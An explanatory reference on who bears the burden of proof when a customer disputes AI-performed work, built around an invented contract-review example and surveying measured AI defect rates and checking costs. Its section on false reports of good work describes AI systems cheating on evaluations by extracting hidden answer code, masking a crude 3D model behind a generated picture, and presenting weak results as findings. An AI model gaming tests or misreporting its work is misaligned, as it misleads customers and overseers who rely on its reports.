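# Who must prove that work done by an AI system was good or bad

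## The dispute, and the legal terms needed to follow it

When two parties disagree about a fact and the evidence does not settle it, courts and arbitrators decide the case using rules called the burden of proof. These rules apply to every kind of civil claim, but they matter particularly for work done by AI systems. An AI system can read or analyse a large body of documents for much less than a person would charge to check the result. If a customer calls the work poor and the seller calls it sound, both may therefore find that proving the point costs more than it is worth.

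Suppose a company has 4,000 contracts with suppliers, and its owners plan to sell it. Some of the contracts contain a clause that lets the supplier leave if the company changes ownership. The company pays $20,000 to have an AI system read the contracts and flag every one that has such a clause, and the firm that runs the system promises to find 95% of them. After the sale, a supplier whose contract the review did not flag uses its clause to end its contract, and the company wants its $20,000 back. Lawyers would charge $100,000 to review all the contracts again. The sections that follow all use this example. Its figures are invented, and the calculations based on them are this reference's own.

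The company is the *customer*, the party that ordered the work and disputes its quality. The *AI contractor* is whoever earns the fee and is responsible for the work, which today means the firm that runs the system. AI systems cannot now be contracting parties. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes them as the property of the companies that create them, and contracts with them as unenforceable at best. Some scholars, including Salib and Goldstein, propose giving advanced systems the right to make contracts, along with rights to hold property and to sue in tort.

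The missed contract does not by itself show that the AI contractor broke its promise to find 95% of the clauses. If 200 of the 4,000 contracts had such a clause, it could miss ten and still have kept that promise. To learn what share it found, somebody has to read the contracts that the review passed over and count the clauses it missed. That is expensive, because lawyers would charge $25 a contract, while the AI system did the job for $5. The *checking cost* is what a given party would have to spend to establish whether the work was good, to the satisfaction of an adjudicator (the judge or arbitrator who decides the case). For now, assume it is $100,000 for either side.

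### Who must bring evidence, and who loses if doubt remains

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two different things. The New York Courts library guide *What is burden of proof?* distinguishes the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion.

The *burden of production* is the duty to bring evidence on a point or lose on it. *Section 110* of the California Evidence Code (1965) defines it as a party's obligation to introduce enough evidence "to avoid a ruling against him on the issue". A party needs less evidence to meet this burden than to win. New York Courts explain that the judge gives the party every favourable inference that its evidence can reasonably support, then considers whether somebody could rationally find for it.

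Suppose the customer has this burden. If it offers only a complaint, the case ends. If it brings the unflagged contract and the supplier's letter of departure, the outcome is less clear, because an adjudicator might well think that one miss gives no rational basis for finding that the review missed more than one clause in twenty. If the customer also pays a lawyer to read a sample of the unflagged contracts, and the lawyer finds several more misses, the case probably goes forward. The burden may then shift. The California Evidence Code places it on whichever party would lose if no more evidence were offered, so a damaging enough sample would oblige the AI contractor to respond with evidence of its own.

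The *burden of persuasion* matters at the end of the case, when it determines who loses if the adjudicator is still undecided after all the evidence. Suppose one side's expert puts the share of clauses found at 93%, the other side's expert puts it at 97%, and the adjudicator has no reason to prefer either. If the customer has the burden of persuasion, it loses the whole $20,000. An adjudicator who thinks the chances are even cannot award half the fee, because the law treats a disputed fact as either having happened or not having happened. In the House of Lords child-protection case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann said, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." He compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to discharge it, the value is 0 and the court treats the fact as not having happened.

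Both burdens usually start with the same party. The California Evidence Code initially places the burden of production on the party with the burden of proof, which in California law means the burden of persuasion. That party is usually the plaintiff. In an excerpt in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), the US Supreme Court starts from the "ordinary default rule" that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, but acknowledges that the rule has exceptions. In the running example, the customer has already paid and wants its money back, so both burdens fall on the customer by default. From here on, "the burden" alone means the burdens of production and persuasion together, held by one party.

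### How sure the adjudicator must be

The *standard of proof* is how sure the adjudicator must be before accepting a fact. California's *Evidence Code section 115* calls this a "requisite degree of belief" and lists several levels, including a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing proof, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The default is preponderance, which means more likely than not.

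The 95% in the contract is the share of clauses that the review had to find, whereas the standard of proof is how confident the adjudicator must be in a claim to accept it. Under the preponderance standard, a customer with the burden of proof must show a more than 50% chance that the review found less than 95% of the clauses.

American courts seldom raise the standard of proof in civil cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the distributor argued that they were exempt. The law required the employer to prove the exemption, and the lower courts required it to do so by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, explaining that this standard lets both sides share the risk of error roughly equally. It named three main situations that justify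 a higher standard: a statute requires it, the Constitution requires it, or (rarely) the government is taking unusual coercive action against someone, such as removing citizenship. A dispute over a $20,000 document review does not fall into any of these categories.

The employees had argued for a higher standard of proof partly because the employer controlled much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded, noting that employers also control most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A customer might make the same complaint about an AI contractor that holds all the logs of its system's work. On this reasoning, the complaint is a poor argument for holding the contractor to a higher standard, though it may still be a good argument for making the contractor present its evidence first.

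How sure the court must be and who has to bring evidence are separate questions. The first would settle the second if a court that saw no evidence never had a reason to lean either way, because it would then not be more than 50% sure and the plaintiff would lose. But *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997), an economic analysis, shows that a court can learn something from the parties' silence, depending on what they expected to happen if they kept quiet. In its example, an undisputed videotape reveals perfectly whether the defendant was careless. Both parties know what is on the tape and can produce it, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody does. If nobody shows it, the court should conclude that the defendant was careless, since a careful defendant would have played it. That conclusion holds whether the court needs to be 1% sure or 99% sure.

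Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production, and treat the burden of persuasion as part of the standard of proof. They concede that the burden and the standard are hard to separate in practice, because deciding how much evidence meets a burden is much like deciding how sure to be. For the customer in the example, both affect the cost of checking. Re-reviewing a sample of the contracts costs less than re-reviewing them all but leaves more doubt, so a stricter standard would probably require a bigger sample and cost more.

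### Presumptions and rebuttal

A *presumption* lets a party prove one fact by proving another. California Evidence Code section 600 defines it as an assumption that the law requires the adjudicator to make once another fact is established. An inference is weaker because it is a conclusion the adjudicator may reasonably draw but does not have to.

Imagine that a legislature passed the following rule. Once a customer shows one contract that the review should have flagged and did not, the adjudicator must presume that the review found less than 95% of the clauses. The missed contract is the trigger. Without the rule, the customer in the example holds one rather weak piece of evidence. With the rule, it wins unless the AI contractor disproves the presumed fact, which lawyers call rebutting the presumption. (Some presumptions are conclusive and allow no rebuttal at all.)

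The evidence needed to rebut a presumption depends on which burden the presumption shifts. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, which applies by default in US federal courts, shifts the burden of producing evidence. Rule 301 of the Idaho Rules of Evidence does the same in that state's courts and defines the burden in more detail. Under the Idaho rule, the AI contractor would have to produce enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is false. Otherwise, the adjudicator would have to treat the fact as proved. The burden of persuasion would stay with the customer.

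Suppose the AI contractor produces a test in which its system found 96% of the clauses in a set of contracts that lawyers had already marked up. A reasonable person could conclude from this that the review met the promise. Under section 604 of the California Evidence Code, the presumption then no longer applies, and the adjudicator decides on the evidence as if there had never been a presumption. The missed contract remains in evidence, and the adjudicator decides how much weight to give it.

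The California Evidence Code, in its 2009 text, also provides for presumptions that shift the burden of proof itself. If one of those applied, the test result might not be enough for the AI contractor to win. The AI contractor would have to persuade the adjudicator that this review of these 4,000 contracts found at least 95% of the clauses, and it would lose if the adjudicator remained undecided. Producing a test it already has on file costs the AI contractor almost nothing, but persuading the adjudicator may cost it the full $100,000.

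### When proof costs more than the claim

If each side pays for its own evidence and only the full re-review would satisfy the adjudicator, a customer who bears the burden of proof must spend $100,000 to recover $20,000. Even if it were certain to win, it would end up $80,000 worse off by pursuing the claim, so it doesn't, and the AI contractor keeps the fee. If the AI contractor bears the burden instead, it must spend $100,000 to protect $20,000, so it is better off returning the money. Both results are the same whether the review was good or bad.

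| Who has the burden | The review found 95% or more | The review found less than 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | AI contractor keeps $20,000, rightly | AI contractor keeps $20,000, wrongly |
| AI contractor | Customer recovers $20,000, wrongly | Customer recovers $20,000, rightly |

When proof costs more than the claim is worth, neither side proves its case. The party with the burden then loses whatever the truth is, so a rule of procedure decides who gets the money. The Black's Law Dictionary definition that New York Courts quote covers a party who loses for lack of evidence, and also one who loses "when the answer is simply too difficult to find".

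Hay and Spier assume that presenting evidence costs little enough that a party will always do it if it needs to and the evidence is on its side. The party with the burden then presents the evidence when it is favourable and stays silent when it is not, the other party never presents anything, and the right side wins under either rule. The burden changes only who pays for the proof, and Hay and Spier derive a formula for placing it where the expected cost is lowest. In the running example, evidence costs five times too much for their assumption to hold. That cost also undermines the lesson of the videotape, because an AI contractor would stay silent whether its review was excellent or terrible.

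That observation depends on the numbers. If the customer had sued for the loss of the supplier and valued that loss at $400,000, the re-review would have been worth buying for whichever side expected a favourable result. The calculation also changes if the court can order the loser to pay for the winner's evidence, or if the adjudicator will accept a small sample instead of the full re-review.

### Opportunism on each side

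*Opportunism* here means exploiting what the other side cannot prove. When the customer has the burden of proof, the AI contractor can profit by passing off poor work as good. When the AI contractor has the burden, the customer can reject good work to avoid paying for it.

For the AI contractor the temptation is to skimp. In an appendix, Hay and Spier show that when the plaintiff has the burden, the defendant will take care if

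k < p × j

where k is the cost of taking care, p is the probability of harm without it, and j is the plaintiff's loss. (They write p with a subscript.) The right-hand side is what carelessness costs the defendant on average, and it is that large only because a plaintiff harmed by carelessness always goes on to prove it. If proof is too dear, the plaintiff never does, and the right-hand side falls to zero. In the example, k might be the price of running the system over the contracts a second time. An AI contractor that expects no customer ever to measure its work has no legal reason to pay for a second run, or to worry whether 95% was an honest promise in the first place. It may have commercial reasons, such as wanting the customer to come back.

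If the AI contractor bears the burden of proof, the customer has the advantage. A promise of 95% allows for some misses, so a customer who looks around a little can often find a real one to complain about, however good the review was. The customer may not even need a hearing. Hay and Spier point out that a defendant with the burden will pay to settle a meritless claim to avoid the cost of disproving it, and that a plaintiff who knows this may sue anyway. If proving its case would cost the AI contractor $3,000, a customer with a baseless complaint could extract up to $3,000. If it would cost $100,000, the most the customer could extract is the fee itself.

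An honest complaint and an opportunistic one look alike from the outside, because telling them apart would take the check that nobody will pay for. The dispute itself is hard for the same reason. Hay and Spier therefore warn courts against inferring much from a plaintiff's decision to sue, and they add that a defendant's denial is not necessarily a good signal either.

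## Deciding what has to be proved: a result, careful work or an honest report

The cost of proving a case depends partly on the complaint. In the example, the customer has so far complained that the review found less than 95% of the clauses. It could instead complain that the AI contractor worked carelessly, or that it gave a false account of its work. People call the work "defective" in all three situations, but each complaint needs different evidence, and a review can fail on one count and pass on another. For example, a careful review may miss its target because many of the contracts are bad scans, while a careless one may reach 97% by luck.

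### Results and best efforts

French lawyers distinguish an *obligation de résultat*, a duty to achieve a particular result, from an *obligation de moyens*, a duty to make proper efforts towards one. A carrier normally owes a result, so if a parcel never arrives, the sender has to prove only that, and the carrier must pay unless it proves that an event beyond its control prevented delivery. A doctor normally owes only proper efforts, because nobody can promise a cure, so a patient who does not recover has to prove what the doctor did wrong. According to Association Henri Capitant (2025), a French legal association, people harmed by AI can be compensated under the Civil Code's ordinary rules on broken contracts, among other rules. A French court would therefore presumably ask which of these duties an AI contractor owed.

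The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, make the same distinction. Article 5.1.4, reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, requires a party that owes a specific result to achieve it. A party that owes best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do. Neither this article nor the next mentions the burden of proof, but the wording determines what has to be proved, which is that the result was not achieved or, where best efforts were owed, that the party did less than a reasonable one would have done.

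When a contract does not make clear which duty a party took on, article 5.1.5, also in UNILEX, lists four factors to consider: how the contract expresses the duty, the price and other terms, how much risk the result normally involves, and how far the other party can influence the performance. In the example, the wording suggests a duty of result, because the AI contractor promised to find 95% of the clauses. The price is harder to interpret, because a fee so far below what lawyers would charge may mean that the customer was not buying a guarantee, or only that the system is cheap to run. The customer has some influence, because it supplies the contracts and illegible ones would hurt the review. An adjudicator would probably still find a duty of result, because the promise is so specific. If the contract had said only "review these contracts", a duty of best efforts would be the more natural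 reading.

Parties may choose a best-efforts duty because they are unsure of success when they sign, according to Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of transnational commercial law. AI work can involve similar uncertainty. Danis, Bouffier and Feigean (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle appliquée au secteur de la finance*, traced the legal risks of AI in finance to the uncertainty in its results. But a contractor that cannot guarantee any single answer may still be able to guarantee a rate over thousands of answers, as in the promise of 95%.

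Under English law, a business that supplies a service promises by default to use reasonable care and skill, and it has to achieve a particular result only if the contract requires one. For a contract involving AI, the law firm DAC Beachcroft gives an accuracy threshold as an example of such a result. A customer who relies on the default promise has to prove that the business fell short of what a competent one would have done.

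A duty of result usually suits the customer better, because the customer does not have to prove fault. With AI work, that advantage can disappear, because a shortfall in a review is expensive to prove, whereas anybody can see that a parcel has not arrived. If the review correctly flagged 190 contracts, the customer needs eleven misses to show a rate below 95% (190 out of 201 is 94.5%), and has found only one. If the review actually missed 30, and so found only 86% of the clauses, lawyers reading the unflagged contracts in random order would get through about 1,270 of them, on average, before finding ten more misses. At $25 a contract, the customer would spend almost $32,000 to recover $20,000. Proving carelessness might cost less, because an expert could examine how the AI contractor set up and ran its system without reading the contracts, but the contractor holds the records the expert would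 need.

A badly chosen result also leaves room to cheat. The AI contractor could keep its promise to find every clause by flagging all 4,000 contracts, but the customer would then have to pay lawyers to read them all, so the agreement should also limit the number of wrong flags. A promise can also be too vague. Scott points out in *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* that a phrase like "accurate recommendations" does not establish what to measure, on which cases, or how many errors are acceptable. If the customer wants its money back, each side can then pick the measure that best supports its case.

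### Honest reports

A claim about honesty concerns what the AI contractor told the customer about the work. Suppose the review came with a statement that the system had read every contract twice, but the logs record only one reading for 900 of them. The customer can use the logs to prove the statement false, even if a second reading would have found nothing. To recover damages, the customer will usually also have to prove that it relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

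In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. According to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, it covers negligent misstatement and deceit. To establish deceit, a customer must prove that the AI contractor knew its report was false or did not care whether it was true. For negligent misstatement, the customer must prove that the contractor had a duty to take care over the report and failed to do so. Both are hard to prove if the AI system wrote the report and nobody at the contractor read it. A contract can avoid this difficulty by making the truth of the report a promised result, so the customer has to prove only that the report was false.

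Honesty and competence are separate promises, even when one contract contains both. In an illustration from the UNIDROIT Principles (2004), accountants must write an "honest, thorough and competent report" on a company facing a takeover bid. Through incompetence, they write one that is much too favourable. They have broken the contract, but nothing in the illustration suggests that they lied. Conversely, an AI contractor that promises only honesty can keep its promise while doing very little work, as long as it describes that work truthfully.

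### Which promise fits which work

A lawyer can check the contract review by rereading the contracts and counting the errors, because each contract either has the clause or does not. A promise of a result suits this kind of work because the parties can define the result in advance and, if they are willing to pay for the check, measure it afterwards.

With other work, only later events can show whether it was right. Suppose an AI system estimates the chance that each of the company's suppliers will go bankrupt within a year. Nobody can check the estimates when they arrive. Even a year later, if a supplier given a 10% chance had gone bankrupt, that would not show that the estimate was wrong. For a single forecast, it therefore makes sense to promise careful work and an honest account of the data and method.

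For a large set of forecasts, the contract can also require calibration, which Scott explains as a match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the suppliers given a 10% chance of bankruptcy, about a tenth should go bankrupt. But if 4% of suppliers fail in a typical year, a system can probably be well calibrated just by giving every supplier 4%, which doesn't help the customer see which ones to worry about. The contract would therefore also have to require the system to separate risky suppliers from safe ones.

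A promise about the customer's business results is riskier for both sides, because other things also affect those results. Scott gives the example of a clothing retailer that buys a size-prediction tool and still sees many returns from the shoppers who use it. Those shoppers may have been harder to fit in the first place.

Some work can be checked only by asking other experts. Suppose the company asks an AI system whether its owners should sell the business whole or in parts. Whichever they choose, they will never see how the alternative would have turned out. An adjudicator therefore couldn't tell whether a promise of correct advice had been kept, so a promise of careful work and an honest account of the sources and calculations behind the advice fits better.

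Testimony from an expert who would have given different advice is not enough to prove carelessness in such work. Under the English *Bolam* test, professionals are not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of their peers would accept. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which deals with medical claims, concludes that the test still applies where AI is involved. A test like this protects an AI contractor whose advice was sound but unpopular, though it may also protect one that gave poor advice and can find respectable experts to defend it.

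Many jobs combine these kinds of work. The advice on selling the company might include citations and arithmetic, which a person could check fairly easily, and a judgement about buyers, which only experts could assess. The contract can require a correct result for the citations and arithmetic, and careful work for the judgement.

### What counts as care by an AI system

Under current law, the question is whether the people and firms behind an AI system took care. A note from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025) states that a robot can never be personally liable, and applies the ordinary law of fault to the business that operates it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's examples of careless use of AI by professionals, which include failing to investigate a system properly before using it and failing to check its output for errors.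 A customer who believes the AI was careless therefore has to find something the firm did wrong.

This does not settle how good the work should have been. One possible benchmark is a competent member of the profession, which DAC Beachcroft uses for professional negligence involving AI. An adjudicator can ask lawyers how many clauses a lawyer would have missed. But AI systems and people make different mistakes. A system does not get tired after 3,000 contracts, so matching a tired lawyer may be poor work for it. A system may also misread a clause that any lawyer would have understood, yet miss fewer clauses overall. An adjudicator who focused on the misread clause would condemn a review that was better than a lawyer's. The human benchmark is also changing, because professionals may now be negligent for not using AI, as Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*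 explains.

Another standard is what other AI systems can do, which the UNIDROIT wording, "of the same kind", could support. Hughes, Kipperman and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, report that customers increasingly push in negotiations for service targets that reflect what AI can do, including error rates near zero, while providers often hesitate to commit to any targets. Because systems improve so fast, the adjudicator would have to compare the review with what was available at a similar price when the AI contractor did the work. Otherwise, almost any AI contractor would look careless by the time of the hearing.

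The adjudicator could also compare the work with the system's own tested performance. If the system found 96% of the clauses in tests and 85% in this review, something probably went wrong, such as a bad setting or a batch of files that failed to open. This comparison takes little work if the tests already exist, but it favours contractors with low standards. A system that found 70% in tests would pass by finding 70% again. An AI contractor could also test its system on easy contracts, and Scott warns against proving a broad claim using only the easiest part of the work. A system's own record seems useful for detecting when a particular job went wrong, while a comparison with people or other systems is better for deciding whether the firm should have sold the service at all.

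### Contracts that make the customer check

Under their standard terms, providers of AI services promise much less than the AI contractor in the example did. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable for the customer's purposes. OpenAI warrants that the service will broadly match its documentation, but does not guarantee that output will be accurate. In an archived version of its commercial terms, Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for evaluating output and warns against relying on factual statements without checking them independently.

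Under terms like these, which do not promise accuracy, an inaccurate answer does not by itself break the contract. EM Law (2026), an English law firm, explains that a business customer who has acknowledged that some output will be wrong may also be unable to sue over wrong output, under a rule called contractual estoppel. In English law, however, a general disclaimer may be too vague to cover the problem, or may fail the reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A contract cannot remove consumers' statutory rights to satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose.

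A customer who doesn't check the AI's work may recover less in damages, even if no contract clause requires checking. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement accepts contributory negligence, meaning the customer's own carelessness, as a partial defence to claims over AI harms.

Making the customer check is reasonable when checking is easy, or when only the customer knows how much an error would matter. It makes little sense for the contract review, because a customer that had to verify everything would do better to hire the lawyers. It would probably check a few contracts and hope the rest were right, and the AI contractor could then answer almost any complaint by pointing to the clause. The customer might still be able to claim that the contractor was dishonest, because even a careful reading of the output doesn't show how many times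 the system read each contract.

The OpenAI agreement also excludes lost profits and caps liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, with some exceptions, including gross negligence. If the AI contractor's terms did the same and the review was the customer's only purchase, the cap would be $20,000. Unless the customer could prove one of the exceptions, it could not recover the $400,000 loss of its supplier, so the prospect of suing for that sum would not justify an expensive check.

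Suppliers can promise more in negotiated contracts. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes "assist" deals, in which the supplier works under the customer's direction without committing to outcomes, and "deliver" deals, in which it charges a fixed or milestone-based price for a defined scope. These resemble the French duties of effort and result. For deals with performance targets, Mayer Brown suggests statistical acceptance tests, because one successful run of an AI system does not show that the next will succeed.

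An AI contractor that promises a result will often make the promise conditional on the customer's data. Pinsent Masons' *Disputes risk if service contracts fail to specify AI-related customer dependencies* warns that loosely worded conditions make it easier for suppliers to blame their customers for poor performance. If the contract in the example required "all necessary data in suitable form", the AI contractor could blame almost any miss on a bad scan. Mayer Brown recommends requiring the contractor to give prompt notice of a data problem and to verify that the problem caused the failure. The AI contractor then couldn't wait until the customer complained to bring up the bad scans.

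### The claim in the example

If the customer's claim is about the result, it must prove that the contractor promised to find at least 95% of the clauses and that the review found fewer. If the review correctly flagged 190 contracts, the customer must prove that it missed at least eleven others. The customer does not have to explain why the system missed them. If the AI contractor blames illegible scans, a French court would expect the contractor to prove that excuse.

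If the customer claims carelessness instead, it must prove what a competent firm would have done in running the review and that the AI contractor did less. For example, the contractor may never have tried the system on contracts like these, or may have ignored a warning that some files had failed to open. To recover losses from the missed contract, the customer must also show that the contractor would probably have found it with proper care.

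If the customer brings a claim about honesty, it alleges that the AI contractor said the system had read all 4,000 contracts twice when it had not. The customer must prove that the AI contractor said this and that it was false. To get damages, the customer must also prove that it relied on the statement and lost money. It doesn't need a second review of the contracts, but it does need the system's logs, which the AI contractor holds.

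## Estimating how often AI work is bad and what it costs to find out

Whichever claim the customer brings, a sensible choice of who bears the burden of proof depends on the defect rate, meaning the share of delivered jobs that break the promise made about them, and on each side's checking cost. Under one possible rule, the AI contractor loses whenever neither side can prove its case. If nine in ten contract reviews are good, this rule will usually take money from a contractor that kept its promise, but if nine in ten are bad, it will usually lead to the right result.

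Researchers have measured both quantities, though mostly for freelance projects, software and scientific papers rather than for contract review.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can do work that people have been paid to do. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compared each piece of AI work with the professional's version and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

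In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the ranking of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The best system therefore still failed on 58.7% of the projects, and the next two each failed on about 79%.

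Many of these failures would never lead to a serious dispute about proof. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the 2025 systems' deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files, with some in more than one category. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a fault anybody can prove by playing the video. The rate of faults that are expensive to prove, such as clauses missing from a list that looks complete, could be much lower than the failure rate in the index, or higher in work where such faults are typical.

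### Professional tasks, software and research

AI systems did far better on other work in the same year. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares the work of AI models with that of industry experts on professional tasks, 220 of which OpenAI has published. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as close to human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administration, when the best system was failing 97.5% of their own projects. However, parity with experts doesn't show how often AI work is defective, because an expert who prefers a colleague's report to the AI's may still think the AI's was good enough to pay for.

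Software gives a closer comparison with the contract review, because developers often test AI-written code automatically before anyone reads it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their judgements. Some had untidy code, while others did not fix the problem or broke something else.

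That study tested models from 2024 and 2025 and gave each one attempt with no feedback, so a contractor that revised its work before delivery would probably do better. The gap still matters for the example, because an AI contractor that does well on a test may not do as well on the customer's contracts.

The results for research are worse, but the sample is tiny. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders rejected both. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though a second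 run on one of the questions, with a different model, had much the same problems.

A demanding buyer may also find fault with the newest systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A client might still pay for the work. The defect rate depends on what the contractor promised, and a contractor can honestly sell work below the standard an employer would set for its own staff.

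### False reports of good work

Some AI work looks better than it is because the system found a way to satisfy the test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

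The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. If METR counted those attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it left them out, the figure was 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, the figure was more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three reliable. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

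Whoever scores a test can greatly change the result by deciding what counts as success. If an AI contractor tests its system on contracts that lawyers have already marked up, and the system can access the lawyers' answers, a score of 96% doesn't show a customer how well it finds clauses. An adjudicator would need to know how the contractor ran the test as well as the score.

False reports also occur in commissioned work. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to supply a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the work was good.

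In the research experiment, the agents were repeatedly warned that their papers were poor. Kirgis and colleagues told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, and their final papers presented weak negative results as real findings. If an AI contractor's system had left a similar record, the customer could use it to argue that the contractor had reason to know its report was too favourable. Whether such records can be trusted is a separate question.

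None of this gives a rate of false reporting for ordinary paid work. METR notes that the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of the task and on the instructions around it, so a rate from one setup may not apply in another. The evidence does support some suspicion of defect rates based only on automated tests, because work that passes a test by cheating is counted as good.

### What it costs to check

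Judging AI work can take much less time than doing the work. In the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.), a judge took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a piece of work was acceptable. Three judges together spent about 34 minutes, roughly 5% of the 11.5 hours a professional would typically have needed to do the work.

The judges could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which a customer normally doesn't have. They could also stop as soon as they found a serious fault. Omissions are particularly hard to see without something to compare the work with. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers chose a set of papers and had an AI model write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of the papers. The researchers could discover this because they had a list of the papers. The customer in the example has no list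 of the contracts that contain the clause, because that list is what it paid for.

At the other extreme, Kirgis and colleagues report that they studied only two AI-written research papers because experts took days to grade each one in depth. The agents used less than half of their $3,000 model budget, so two days of an expert's time on a paper, at $1,000 a day, would have cost more than the model did.

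When AI helps people produce work faster but not check it faster, they check a smaller share of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person, which suggests that somebody read the code with some care, fell from 39% to 21%.

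Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. That time includes waiting, so the extra labour may have been smaller or larger. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that this measure misses many defects. An unnoticed fault does not lead anyone to undo the change. Similarly, a low rate of complaints from an AI contractor's customers may mean that the work is good or that hardly anyone checks it.

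Having another AI system check the work can cut the cost. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older systems. On newer systems, it accepted far more work than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of what it accepted. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so a tool like this may help a customer choose between contractors, but using it as evidence that a particular job was good would favour the contractor.

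In the example, the AI contractor could run its system over the 4,000 contracts again for less than its $20,000 fee. Finding the same clauses again would not prove much, because the system might well repeat its mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, gives this worry some support. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, far more often than two human reviewers did. Lawyers would probably still have to read the contracts to produce proof that satisfied an adjudicator, so $100,000 remains a reasonable assumption for both sides.

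### When the experts disagree

Paying for an expert check does not guarantee a clear answer. In METR's study of software, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the same projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of them. An expert witness who judged work the same way would reject almost a third of usable work. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They also worked without some of their usual automated checks.

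METR used the 68% to correct its results. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR reported a score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. An adjudicator could similarly give the expert some work known to be good alongside the disputed work, without saying which is which. If the expert judged both to be bad, that would not help the customer's case. Adding this work makes the check fairer but more expensive.

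Reviewers of scientific papers disagree too. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. For work like this, whether a customer wins a dispute might depend on which expert judges it.

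Experts also notice different faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that the points two human reviewers raised about the same paper overlapped by only 3.4%. The reviewers may well have agreed about whether the paper was good. But if one expert usually overlooks most of what another would mention, a report that finds no faults is weak evidence that the work has none.

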